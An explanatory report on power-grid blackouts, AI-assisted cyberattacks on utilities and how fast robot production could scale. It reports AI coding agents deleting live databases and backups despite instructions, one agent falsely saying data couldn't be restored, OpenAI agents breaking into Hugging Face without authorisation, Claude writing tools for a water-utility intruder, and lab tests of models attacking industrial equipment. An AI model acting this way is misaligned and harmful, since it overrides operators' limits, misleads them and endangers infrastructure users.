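| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, and the grid collapses |

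The losses up to 12:33:18 total just over 2.5 GW if the 317 MW of extra demand came from rooftop solar panels switching off. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reported that investigators couldn't be sure of that, and that customers may instead have used more power.

The wind and solar plants had been absorbing reactive power. When one disconnected, voltage rose and tripped the protective relays at others. Most of these plants worked at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. Even before the large disconnections, about 500 MW of big renewable plants had reduced their output, so they absorbed less reactive power just as the grid needed them to absorb more.

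Spain had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, which could have lowered the voltage, but operators had to connect them by hand. They had disconnected some a few minutes earlier, when the oscillations pulled the voltage down. By 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and the operators didn't have time to connect the rest.

The safety margins were also thin. Most of Europe runs its 400 kV networks at up to 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV, which was also the highest voltage at which some generators had to stay connected. Other plants had set their relays to disconnect sooner than the rules allowed, or without the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass. The Granada transformer disconnected because the voltage was too high on the side where the wind and solar plants connected, even though the main network on its other side was at 417.9 kV, well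 within the normal range.

The high voltage that blacked out Spain and Portugal was too brief to count as a voltage violation under the official method of classifying grid incidents. Voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its reference level for 16 seconds, according to the chapter of the final report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). The method counts a violation only after 30 seconds.

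### Why load shedding didn't save the grid

Frequency dropped only near the end of the blackout, although the collapse at first looked like the frequency example. In May 2025, the university in Erlangen and Nuremberg (FAU, 2025) attributed it to sudden, massive losses of generation that made frequency drop. But for most of the 84 seconds, the Iberian grid was still connected to the much larger continental one, and the formula suggests that it should have survived losing 2.5 GW over more than a minute.

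Load shedding started as designed, but it was the wrong remedy for high voltage. Cutting off customers helps when there is too little generation, but it can push voltage even higher because the lines then carry less power. Relays that disconnect a whole district also disconnect its rooftop solar panels, so they remove some supply along with the demand.

The panel simulated a grid with more inertia and found that Spain and Portugal would still have fallen out of step with Europe. Many people had blamed a lack of inertia because solar panels have no rotors. More capacity to absorb reactive power could have stopped the cascade. Damian Cortinas, the chair of ENTSO-E's board, said that Spain's growing reliance on renewable energy had played no role, according to *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says* in The Sun (Malaysia). This seems slightly too generous, given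 how the wind and solar plants behaved, but they were following Spanish rules that required a fixed power factor. The panel recommended letting these plants respond to voltage directly, which existing equipment can do.

### Sixteen hours to restart

Operators have to restart a grid in stages, because most power stations need electricity to run their pumps and controls before they can produce any. They begin with the few stations that can start without outside power, which is called a *black start*. They connect each one to a small group of customers, keep supply and demand balanced within this electrical island, and then join it to others. If they connect too many customers at once, the island collapses and they have to begin again.

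*Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) explains that Spain restarted with power from France and Morocco, and later with its own black starts, while Portugal began with two of its own power stations. Portugal reconnected to Spain after six hours and had its whole transmission network back at 12:22 a.m. Spain needed until about 4 a.m., so its recovery, measured from 12:32, took about 660 times as long as the collapse. Attempts to build electrical islands failed in Galicia, Andalusia and at least four other areas, and neighbouring regions had to supply them. Local network companies and power stations also lost voice communications, which made coordination harder.

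Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, called the international links crucial to the recovery and wants more of them, but Cortinas told Reuters that doubling their capacity would neither have prevented the blackout nor sped up the recovery. Both may be right, because the first link brings power to a dead grid, while a second adds little if operators can only reconnect customers slowly.

### Data centres that leave together

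A sudden loss of demand raises a grid's frequency, just as a loss of generation lowers it. It also raises voltage, because less power is flowing through the lines. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia made about 60 data centres switch to their own back-up power, removing about 1,500 MW of demand. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's large grids, investigated the incident. According to NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances*, operators had not expected the drop in demand because they had planned for large losses of generation but not for such large losses of load.

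The line's own protection had cleared the fault normally. The data centres' back-up systems caused the problem. They switch to batteries when voltage dips, and after several dips in a short time, many stay off the grid until somebody switches them back by hand. Bauer (2025) described this logic as "3 strikes you're out" in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*. It protects the computers from a bad supply, but it meant that the demand didn't return for hours. *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* (Data Center Dynamics) reports that operators had to lower the voltage themselves.

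It happened again in the same area in February 2025, when about 1,500 MW left the grid, according to the regional grid operator PJM, although NERC's chief engineer put the figure at 1,800 MW. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that another 230 kV line fault, at 07:56 on 22 July 2026, caused about 3,800 MW to switch to back-up power, the largest such event PJM has seen. That is more than the generation Spain lost before its grid began to fall out of step.

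PJM is part of a much larger grid than Spain's. Its operators reduced generation and brought the balance back within acceptable limits in nine minutes, well within the 30 they were allowed. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, complained that data centres were "disconnecting too early".

NERC warned about the danger of these losses from data centres in its *Incident Review* of the 2024 event. In January 2026 it published another review, about cryptocurrency mines that cut their demand when voltage dips (NERC 2026). The reviews advise grid companies, but the protective settings belong to the data centres and mines. In March 2025 NERC was still asking whether it should register large customers and write standards for them.

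A single back-up system that disconnects too readily hardly matters, but thousands with similar settings in one county will react together. Uniform software created a similar problem when one faulty file crashed millions of Windows machines. By December 2024, the local power company, Dominion, had contracts covering 40 GW of data centres, 88% more than in July.

### Small units under remote control

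Solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current. Manufacturers can often monitor inverters and change their settings over the internet. If each home system supplies 5 kW, 600,000 of them supply 3 GW, the amount lost in the frequency example. A central management system connected to that many inverters could therefore affect the grid as much as several large power stations.

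In Spain, grid operators could neither see nor control most rooftop systems, so the panel relied on data from two inverter manufacturers to learn how those systems had behaved. The same remote connection might let a manufacturer fix bad settings on all its inverters without visiting the sites. But an error or an intruder in the system that sends the settings could spread harmful ones the same way. A grid with many small sources is harder to attack one site at a time, but this protects it much less if one company can send instructions to them all.

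On 29 December 2025, in cold, snowy weather, hackers attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Their aim was purely destructive, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team. The grid operator lost contact with the wind and solar farms and couldn't control them remotely, but they kept producing electricity. Security software at the heating plant blocked the destructive program, so the heat stayed on.

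Investigators later disclosed an attack on a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. The attack shut down a steam turbine and part of the water treatment system. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), the staff reacted quickly and restored operation after a short outage, and no customer lost heat. It took more than three months to work out how the attackers had done it.

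The attackers made the change quickly, but they had already been inside the large plant's network for a long time, so defenders had far longer to catch them than the events of that morning suggest. The outcome is reassuring about the customers' supply but less so about the equipment, because the intruders did stop a real turbine.

### What a $100 billion attack would take

Matthew van der Merwe estimated that an AI-assisted attack on the US grid would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of economic damage. That is about $140 of damage per person per day. His estimate appears in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, which the AI policy institute GovAI published in July 2026.

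The scenario involves 700 million person-days without power, which GovAI puts at roughly 10,000 times the toll of any recorded cyberattack on a grid. If all 50 million people affected by the Iberian blackout had lost power for the full 16 hours, the total would have been about 33 million person-days, under 5% of GovAI's figure.

Attackers could try to keep the power off for a week by physically damaging important equipment, or by causing a cascade and then repeatedly interfering with the restart. GovAI found no single technical skill that would make either possible. The main obstacle is organisational, because the attackers would have to coordinate many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. An AI system that supplied one missing skill would therefore not be enough, but AI agents that could do much of the planning and operating might make that coordination easier.

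GovAI concluded that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safety measures. AI that let unskilled people carry out such an attack would probably create worse dangers elsewhere. The most capable states may already be able to attempt one, but fear of retaliation seems to deter them outside an active conflict. GovAI thought attacks causing $10 billion of damage looked "qualitatively easier" and suggested they might make a more useful warning threshold. More groups could attempt an easier attack, and some might expect a milder response, though this doesn't necessarily make such an attack likely.

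*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a scenario of this smaller kind, in which 3 to 5 GW of demand disappears and about a million customers lose power. The attacker in the scenario is a leading state that wants to cause billions of dollars in losses without making retaliation certain.

Some researchers think the subject attracts too much fear. *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025) compares cyberattacks with hurricanes, which already cause large blackouts, and argues that a large attack on the grid would be extremely difficult to carry out. The record so far supports this argument. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reports that the United States had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid up to March 2026, although a senior energy official told McDonnell that adversaries had a growing number of places to attack.

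### From hours to months

Several features of grids limit how far a failure spreads and how long it lasts. In the April 2025 Iberian blackout, the lines between Spain and France disconnected about two seconds after the two countries' grids began to fall out of step, which kept the collapse from spreading to the rest of Europe. France lost about 7 MW of demand, and one nuclear plant disconnected. A cascade that crosses one border in seconds may stop at the next, unless the neighbouring grid is already under strain.

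Some protection is mechanical. On many turbines, if the rotor turns too fast, a weight held by a spring moves outward and triggers a shutoff of the steam. The device has no network connection, so nobody can disable it by sending an instruction. Newer plants often use electronic devices instead, which are more precise but may be vulnerable to the same faults or intruders as other software.

The relays that helped cause Spain's blackout also protected its power stations from damage, which is why the country had power again the next morning. Restart plans depend on undamaged equipment. The panel recommended realistic black-start tests every three years, joint training, and at least 24 hours of independent voice communications for grid operators and important power stations. Spain would probably have benefited from more practice, since six attempts to build islands failed.

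Large transformers, which raise voltage for long-distance transmission and lower it again near customers, can't be restarted once they burn out. An operator can close an open circuit breaker in a moment, but melted windings have to be rebuilt in a factory. Repairing damaged large transformers or generators can take months, according to Georgia Tech. Replacing a large transformer can take longer, because it may weigh hundreds of tonnes and manufacturers often build it to order for a particular site. In the mid-2020s, buyers commonly waited two years or more for one.

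A two-year wait for a new transformer doesn't have to mean a two-year blackout. Suppose a city has three equal transformers and needs two of them when demand is highest. If it lost one, customers wouldn't notice. If it lost two, it would have half the capacity it needs at those times, and the power company would have to cut off districts in turn until it found a spare, brought in power by another route or received a new transformer. Companies keep some spares and can lend them to each other, which works well after one fire but badly after thirty. An attacker who wanted months of disruption would therefore have to destroy many transformers in different places, and would face much the same coordination problem that GovAI described.

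## What AI agents can do to working infrastructure today

Whether AI could ease the coordination problem that GovAI described depends on how much of an attack AI agents can plan and carry out themselves. An AI agent uses tools to take a series of actions, such as running commands, with little or no human input at each step. Researchers have tested agents mostly on simulated plants and laboratory equipment. Attackers have used AI against real utilities, but in the best-documented case they never gained access to the utility's pumps. Most of the agents known to have damaged working systems had permission to use those systems.

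### Planning an attack on paper

Frenos, a company that sells security to industrial operators, published a study of ten AI models in October 2026. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, the study included 16,980 tests, but only 2,520 of them were attempts at complete attack plans. Another 13,884 were single decisions, and 576 were runs in a simulator.

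For each plan, Frenos told the model about the target, the attacker's starting access, the available actions and the goal. The model had to link these into a workable sequence, and the researchers then checked in a simulation whether the plan would have reached the goal, according to Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*.

Three commercial models succeeded in 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also classed as frontier models, meaning the most capable available, succeeded in 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9%. The better of two foreign open-weight models succeeded in 36.2%, and the better of two American ones in 5.2%. The gap between the frontier models is strangely wide. Some may have refused to help rather than failed at the task, but outsiders can't easily check because Frenos didn't name any of the models.

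Frenos acknowledged that some plans left out critical steps or assumed access the attacker didn't have. It also said the study didn't show that AI could choose targets or carry out attacks without human direction. But its co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, that the researchers had used a fairly simple setup and that a better one might have raised the scores. Frenos has a commercial interest in alarming results, but the 90% figure is believable for what it measures, because language models are good at ordering known steps towards a known goal in other fields.

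### From plans to laboratory equipment

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has models plan and carry out attacks on two simulated networks it built. The Last Ones imitates a company's office network, and attacking it takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours for a human expert. Cooling Tower imitates an industrial site, and attacking it takes 7 steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

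Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, the industrial site, when AISI tested it in April 2026, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But it got stuck in the sections on ordinary office computing, so the failure is little evidence of how skilled it is with industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 didn't complete Cooling Tower either, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

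In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

| Model | Office network | Industrial site |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

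Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI's task was also easier than most real attacks in three ways: the model started inside the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

The lack of a penalty for setting off alarms matters a lot because it lets an attacker keep trying. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and failures have no consequences, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7^10). If the first failure alerts the staff and they close the way in, the attacker's chance is only 30%. AISI is building new simulations with active defences, which should help show which figure is more realistic.

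Experts disagree about how easily defenders would notice an attack by AI agents. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in March 2026 that attacks by then-current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), though that judgement predates Mythos Preview. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which used a separate set of simulated networks, also found that models left warning signals, and that the same model's results varied greatly from run to run. But in October Paul Shaver, who works on industrial security at Armadin, told Sabin that agents could already explore a network without necessarily triggering alerts.

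Less capable models are catching up at attacking the office network. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release. It completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. The two institutes didn't report a result for the industrial site, and success in an office network doesn't prove that a model could operate a water works.

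Booz Allen, a US government contractor that sells cyber defence, tested AI models on real industrial hardware. Its laboratory in Virginia contains hundreds of devices wired like a factory, including controllers, sensors, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the company told the models the network's boundaries but gave them no engineering documents. The models met all eight of the company's objectives, and in the last test one took control of the robotic arm and moved it.

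In one run, a model got from the outer defences into the control zone in just over 16 minutes, though this was not an average. The models had to wait for a person's approval before any physical action. Firewalls and monitoring tools slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, and one controller at first rejected a stop command, but the models often found another way. In a run that fast, an alert is useful only if someone sees it and acts within 16 minutes.

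The models mostly relied on default passwords and the equipment's ordinary means of communication, as a skilled engineer could have done. Booz Allen claims they did in one run what used to take several specialists days. Because the company chose the objectives and built the factory, a perfect score partly reflects how hard it made the test. Still, the result is stronger evidence than a written plan because the models moved a real robotic arm.

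### Attackers who already use AI

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations with help from commercial AI models, including the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's files, and the industrial security company Dragos analysed more than 350 of them.

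According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work after the attacker entered the utility's office network in January. It wrote, tested and revised the attacker's tools, and one control program went from basic to professional within two days. OpenAI's models analysed the data. OpenAI told Infosecurity Magazine that the attacker had used GPT-4.1 to summarise stolen material, and that it had banned the accounts (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*).

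The attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment and no meaningful knowledge of it. But within hours of gaining access to the office network, Claude identified a server linking it to the systems that monitor and control the water works, and rated the server a valuable target. Claude's attempts to log in failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the operational controls.

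One password therefore seems to have protected the waterworks of a very large city. Dragos found this alarming, and argued in *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* that far more attackers know how to break into office networks than industrial ones, and that AI can steer the first group towards industrial targets. Dragos recommends more monitoring of industrial networks and sells tools for it, so it has a commercial interest in the warning. But it also wrote that the models added no new industrial techniques and that it had not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure, which suggests it wasn't only trying to frighten customers.

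In August 2026, five US agencies issued a broader warning that attackers were using AI to write programs that targeted Siemens programmable logic controllers (PLCs) in the United States. These controllers are small, rugged computers that open valves, start pumps and run production lines. The programs were disguised as ordinary monitoring tools and could read and change what a controller does. The warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency.

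The agencies thought the attackers were probably exploring sites and preparing to disrupt them later. They listed possible consequences, from lost production to damaged equipment and injured staff, but didn't attribute any physical damage to these programs. They wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required", but gave no measurement. The weaknesses were familiar ones, such as old software, default passwords and controllers that anyone can reach from the internet. Owners can fix many of these without defences designed for AI.

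Hackers were already disrupting American water systems that summer. In Minnesota, they targeted more than 30 community systems in one week, according to Lawfare's *Iran's Perfectly Calibrated Cyberattack*. The water stayed safe to drink. The worst reported effect was in Braham, which asked residents to use less water for a few hours because it was relying on one water tower. US authorities suspected groups linked to Iran of attacks in at least 12 states, and operators temporarily lost access to their monitoring equipment, according to TechCentral.ie.

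These attacks are weak evidence about AI. It wasn't clear whether the people behind them had also written the Siemens programs. Help Net Security reported in October that nobody had publicly blamed AI for the water attacks or for a separate attack that shut a British gas-turbine plant for four days. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026), citing The Telegraph, reports that the British attack didn't affect the country's wider power supply. Experts told Sabin that AI hadn't fundamentally changed how hackers break in but had cut the time and expertise they need.

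### Agents with permission

Companies now give AI coding agents access to live systems so that the agents can write, test and install software. An agent with this access can do damage without breaking in, and some have deleted things that people needed.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had contributed to a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it deleted the environment it was working on in order to rebuild it, according to people who spoke to the newspaper. Amazon disputed the report. It blamed user error, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than intended and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. The interruption affected one service in one region, a tool customers use to track their spending. Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about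 the interruption and had since started requiring a second person to review access to live systems.

Amazon's reply is fair about who was to blame, but it doesn't fully address the danger. Excessive permissions do no harm until someone uses them, and an agent may use them to do something that even a tired engineer would have hesitated to do. The interruption was far smaller than the company's DynamoDB failure two months earlier.

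Owners have described in detail several cases of AI agents deleting their databases. In July 2025 an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, even though he had told it not to make any changes. The agent wrote that the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin restored it. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to keep test databases separate from live ones.

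Early in 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs free programming courses, was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website. The agent worked from an incomplete record of what was running and issued a command that deleted the courses' live system, including two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found another copy and restored it about a day later. In his published account, Grigorev blamed himself for approving too much without checking. In April 2026 Jer Crane, founder of the software company PocketOS, reported that an agent had deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds. His hosting company later recovered the data.

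These changes were complete before anyone could have intervened, so the outcome depended entirely on whether a copy survived somewhere the agent couldn't reach. Each deletion affected only one company or service, and nobody lost electricity.

We can't tell from these stories how often agents make such mistakes, because nobody publishes a count of the changes agents make without incident. People delete databases too. In 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that stores other people's code, removed the wrong directory late at night and permanently lost about six hours of customers' data. Agents might be more careful than people on average and still cause more accidents in total, if companies let them make a hundred times as many changes.

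In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test, although nobody had authorised them to attack it.

### How much control operators have handed over

For decades, operators of physical systems have let software act without human approval. Grid control centres use automatic generation control, which adjusts the output of power stations every few seconds to keep the frequency steady. These adjustments are too frequent for anyone to approve each one. But engineers wrote the rules the software follows and can work out in advance what it will do, whereas they can't predict a language model's actions in this way.

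Some operators also let systems that learn from data control equipment. Since 2018 Google has let an AI system run the cooling in some of its data centres. Every five minutes it reads thousands of sensors and chooses the settings that should use the least energy. The site's ordinary control system checks each instruction against safety limits, and the staff can switch the AI off at any time. In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let a learning system run part of a chemical plant for 35 days. South Korea's state water company, K-water, uses AI at its Hwaseong works to set chemical doses and schedule pumps.

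Each of these systems does one job within fixed limits. The Google system can make a data centre too warm if its checks fail, but it can't reorganise the network. Language models can do a much wider range of jobs, but grid and water operators mostly use them for advice. In 2025, for example, California's grid operator began a trial of software that reads and summarises reports of equipment outages, a job that engineers otherwise do by hand.

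Cloud companies have gone further in letting agents act. Microsoft offers one that looks for the cause of a failure in a customer's systems, and the customer can choose whether it proposes a repair or carries it out. It makes sense to allow agents more freedom here than in a water system, because a cloud engineer can often reverse a bad change in minutes, whereas a water company can't recall water that has already reached people's taps.

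In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies advised that language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions in industrial plants. They wanted a person to remain responsible for what a plant does, and the plant to be able to keep running if the AI fails. They also preferred setups that send data from the plant to an AI system without giving the system an open connection for sending commands back.

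The guidance has no legal force, and a company under pressure to cut staff could ignore it. The guidance also warns that if AI makes routine decisions for years, operators may lose the skill to make them, and a person who formally approves every action may end up approving whatever appears on the screen.

### What slows an agent in a physical plant

A water company may have pumps from the 1980s next to controllers from last year, and the engineer who connected them may have retired. Two plants that do the same job can differ in almost every detail, so an agent has to start learning again at each site. This lowers the rate of spread in the growth equation for self-spreading code. But many industries use the same few families of controllers, which is partly why the Siemens warning covered everything from food factories to power companies.

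Documentation is often missing or wrong. The manufacturer's manual explains how to change a number in a controller's memory, but not whether that number is a boiler's temperature or a count of bottles, which depends on how the particular plant was programmed. An attacker may not need to know this to stop production, but usually does to wreck a machine. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) treats getting this knowledge as the main obstacle. Kaspersky, a security company, expects AI to weaken this obstacle because industrial firms are typing their engineering problems into public models.

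Researchers used to expect AI to help mainly expert attackers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* that modelling an industrial process could reduce failed attacks by advanced groups but wouldn't improve the work of less sophisticated ones. Contrary to that prediction, the Mexican case suggests that AI can help less sophisticated groups find a target. It doesn't show whether AI can help them cause damage, because Claude never got that far.

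Many hazardous plants also have a separate safety system, with its own sensors and controllers, that shuts the process down if pressure or temperature passes a limit. In 2017 attackers got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Their program contained errors that caused the safety system to shut the plant down. The shutdown was expensive, but it prevented something worse and exposed the attack.

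Staff can often take over and operate equipment by hand. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine by opening circuit breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers themselves and restored power within about six hours. This works only where enough people know how to do it and the equipment still has manual controls. It also takes hours, so it shortens an outage but doesn't prevent one.

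The same obstacles can make an incompetent agent more dangerous. Industrial equipment can be sensitive to unexpected messages, and Sabin notes that even a failed attack could disrupt essential operations. An agent that doesn't know what a controller does might stop a pump while trying to find out. Success rates in simulations could therefore overstate an agent's ability to cause a particular kind of damage and still understate accidental disruption.

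### Crude sabotage and cheap expertise

Around the start of September 2026, saboteurs attacked the German power grid with simple physical devices. At a substation in Brandenburg, they caused two short circuits that temporarily shut down one generating unit. Hours later, an attack on a substation near Cologne disconnected five units with a combined capacity of 4,200 MW. Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) contrasts these attacks with the excitement at the time over OpenAI agents that had been leaving each other messages on an obscure German website. It concludes that low-tech attackers can do much more real damage, at least for now.

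No publicly documented attack in which AI did much of the work has so far disconnected anything close to 4,200 MW. The wider electricity supply also stayed stable during the German attacks, which shows how much a large grid can absorb. Anyone arguing that AI has made infrastructure newly fragile has to explain why an attacker would use AI when simpler methods work.

A saboteur has to go to the substation and may get caught there, while a hacker can work from another country and try many sites. Industrial hacking has been rare partly because few people understand both computer security and plant engineering, and it requires both. Suppose 1,000 groups can break into office networks and ten of them also know how to attack industrial equipment. If AI brings another 50 up to that level, there are six times as many capable groups, even if the original ten have learned nothing new.

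How much this matters depends on whether a lack of knowledge was what held the other groups back. Some criminals may have nothing to gain from breaking a waterworks, and states may have held back for fear of retaliation. The title of Lawfare's article calls the Minnesota attack "perfectly calibrated", which suggests that the attackers could have done more and chose not to. If so, easier access to expertise would change the behaviour of states less than that of small groups with less to lose. As of October 2026, there was no public record of such a group using AI to cause serious physical damage without industrial knowledge of its own. Such a case would be stronger evidence than another laboratory test.

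## How fast people can build factories, data centres and robots

Hackers and saboteurs target existing equipment. If an AI system needed more robots, factories or computers than the world has, people would have to build them until machines could do that work. How fast people build today is therefore the starting point for any claim that AI could build quickly.

### How many robots the world makes

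In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated how quickly factories could produce robots if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They extrapolated from growth rates, including those that followed wars and other sudden jumps in demand, and separately counted the factories, workers and parts needed to build the robots. Both methods assume that people manage and staff the factories, without robots that build more robots or help from superintelligent managers, so the estimates are a baseline that very capable AI might beat.

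| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |

Humanoid production is growing fastest, but from a very small base, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Denain and Rivière put more trust in the figure for four-legged robots, which companies buy for inspection and security.

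If humanoid robot production kept doubling every six months, factories would have made about 21,000 robots in the first half of 2026. Two research firms counted 19,100 and just over 22,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). A Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone, and the head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000, as reported in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026). These sources probably differ in what they include, but growth doesn't seem to have slowed much by any of their figures.

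Doubling times can mislead at this scale. The Chinese company PrimeBOT announced its 5,000th robot on 25 October 2026 and its 10,000th two weeks later, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. If the factory keeps the same pace, the next doubling will take four weeks and the one after that will take eight.

The study's hypothetical jump in demand hasn't happened yet. In a separate review, Epoch AI found that robots typically work 3 to 10 times more slowly than people, and that developers rarely show them handling tasks and settings they weren't trained for. The second problem is more serious, because a slow robot can make up time by working 20 hours a day.

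### What wartime urgency changed

To estimate the effect of a sudden demand for robots, Denain and Rivière looked at industries that had to expand quickly. The last column gives the doubling time of output in months, calculated as 12 × ln 2 / ln m, where m is the factor by which output multiplies each year.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
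| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | under 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 times | over 5 months |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 times | 16 months |

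Governments at war could order car factories, which already had buildings, machine tools and trained workers, to make military vehicles. This explains much of the growth in tank and plane production. American synthetic rubber had no comparable industry to take over. Production grew very quickly, but it started from almost nothing, so the industry took four years to build even though the government paid for it and the army urgently needed tyres.

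Ukraine's small attack drones, which a pilot steers through an on-board camera, needed even less preparation than tanks. People first assembled them in workshops rather than purpose-built factories, and production went on to pass 2 million a year. The modest worldwide figure in the table seems inconsistent with this account, but it may include a lot of production that the war barely affected.

So with enough urgency and money, people can redirect existing factories almost at once and build many new ones at the same time, but they can do much less to shorten the wait for the first new one. Even the fastest wartime industries took about five months to double their output. At that rate, output grows by around half a percent during a 24-hour response, and a millionfold increase takes more than eight years.

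In the cases that Denain and Rivière considered most comparable, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by between 1.4 and 2.2. They then imagined a shock at the end of 2027, when they expect the world to be making about 200,000 humanoids a year, with output doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. Three years later, output would be between

200,000 × (2.5 × 1.4)³ ≈ 9 million and 200,000 × (2.5 × 2.2)³ ≈ 33 million a year,

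which is close to their own range of 10 to 30 million.

The multiplication is the weak step because it assumes that an industry already growing quickly will speed up by the same factor as one that was growing slowly. If humanoid robot production instead grew at the fighter planes' wartime rate, it would reach about 4.4 million a year.

### Factories and gearboxes

The study's second method gives lower numbers, mainly because new factories take time to build. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months, and Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is achievable in China if cost is no constraint, although 10 to 12 is normal. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more. Converting an old plant is quicker. Ford refitted its Louisville factory for electric cars in 8 to 10 months. The schedule depends more on installing precision machines and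 adjusting the whole line until it reliably makes good parts than on putting up the building.

Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 people, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000. Those are manageable numbers for a large country. But the estimate of floor space depends on one company's target. Agility Robotics hopes to make 10,000 humanoids a year in a factory that currently makes a few hundred, and Denain and Rivière assumed it would reach 60% of that target. If the factory made only 500 a year, making 10 million humanoids would require more than ten times as much space. Car factories make about as many vehicles per square foot as the study assumes for robots, so its estimate is reasonable if humanoid factories mature in the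 same way.

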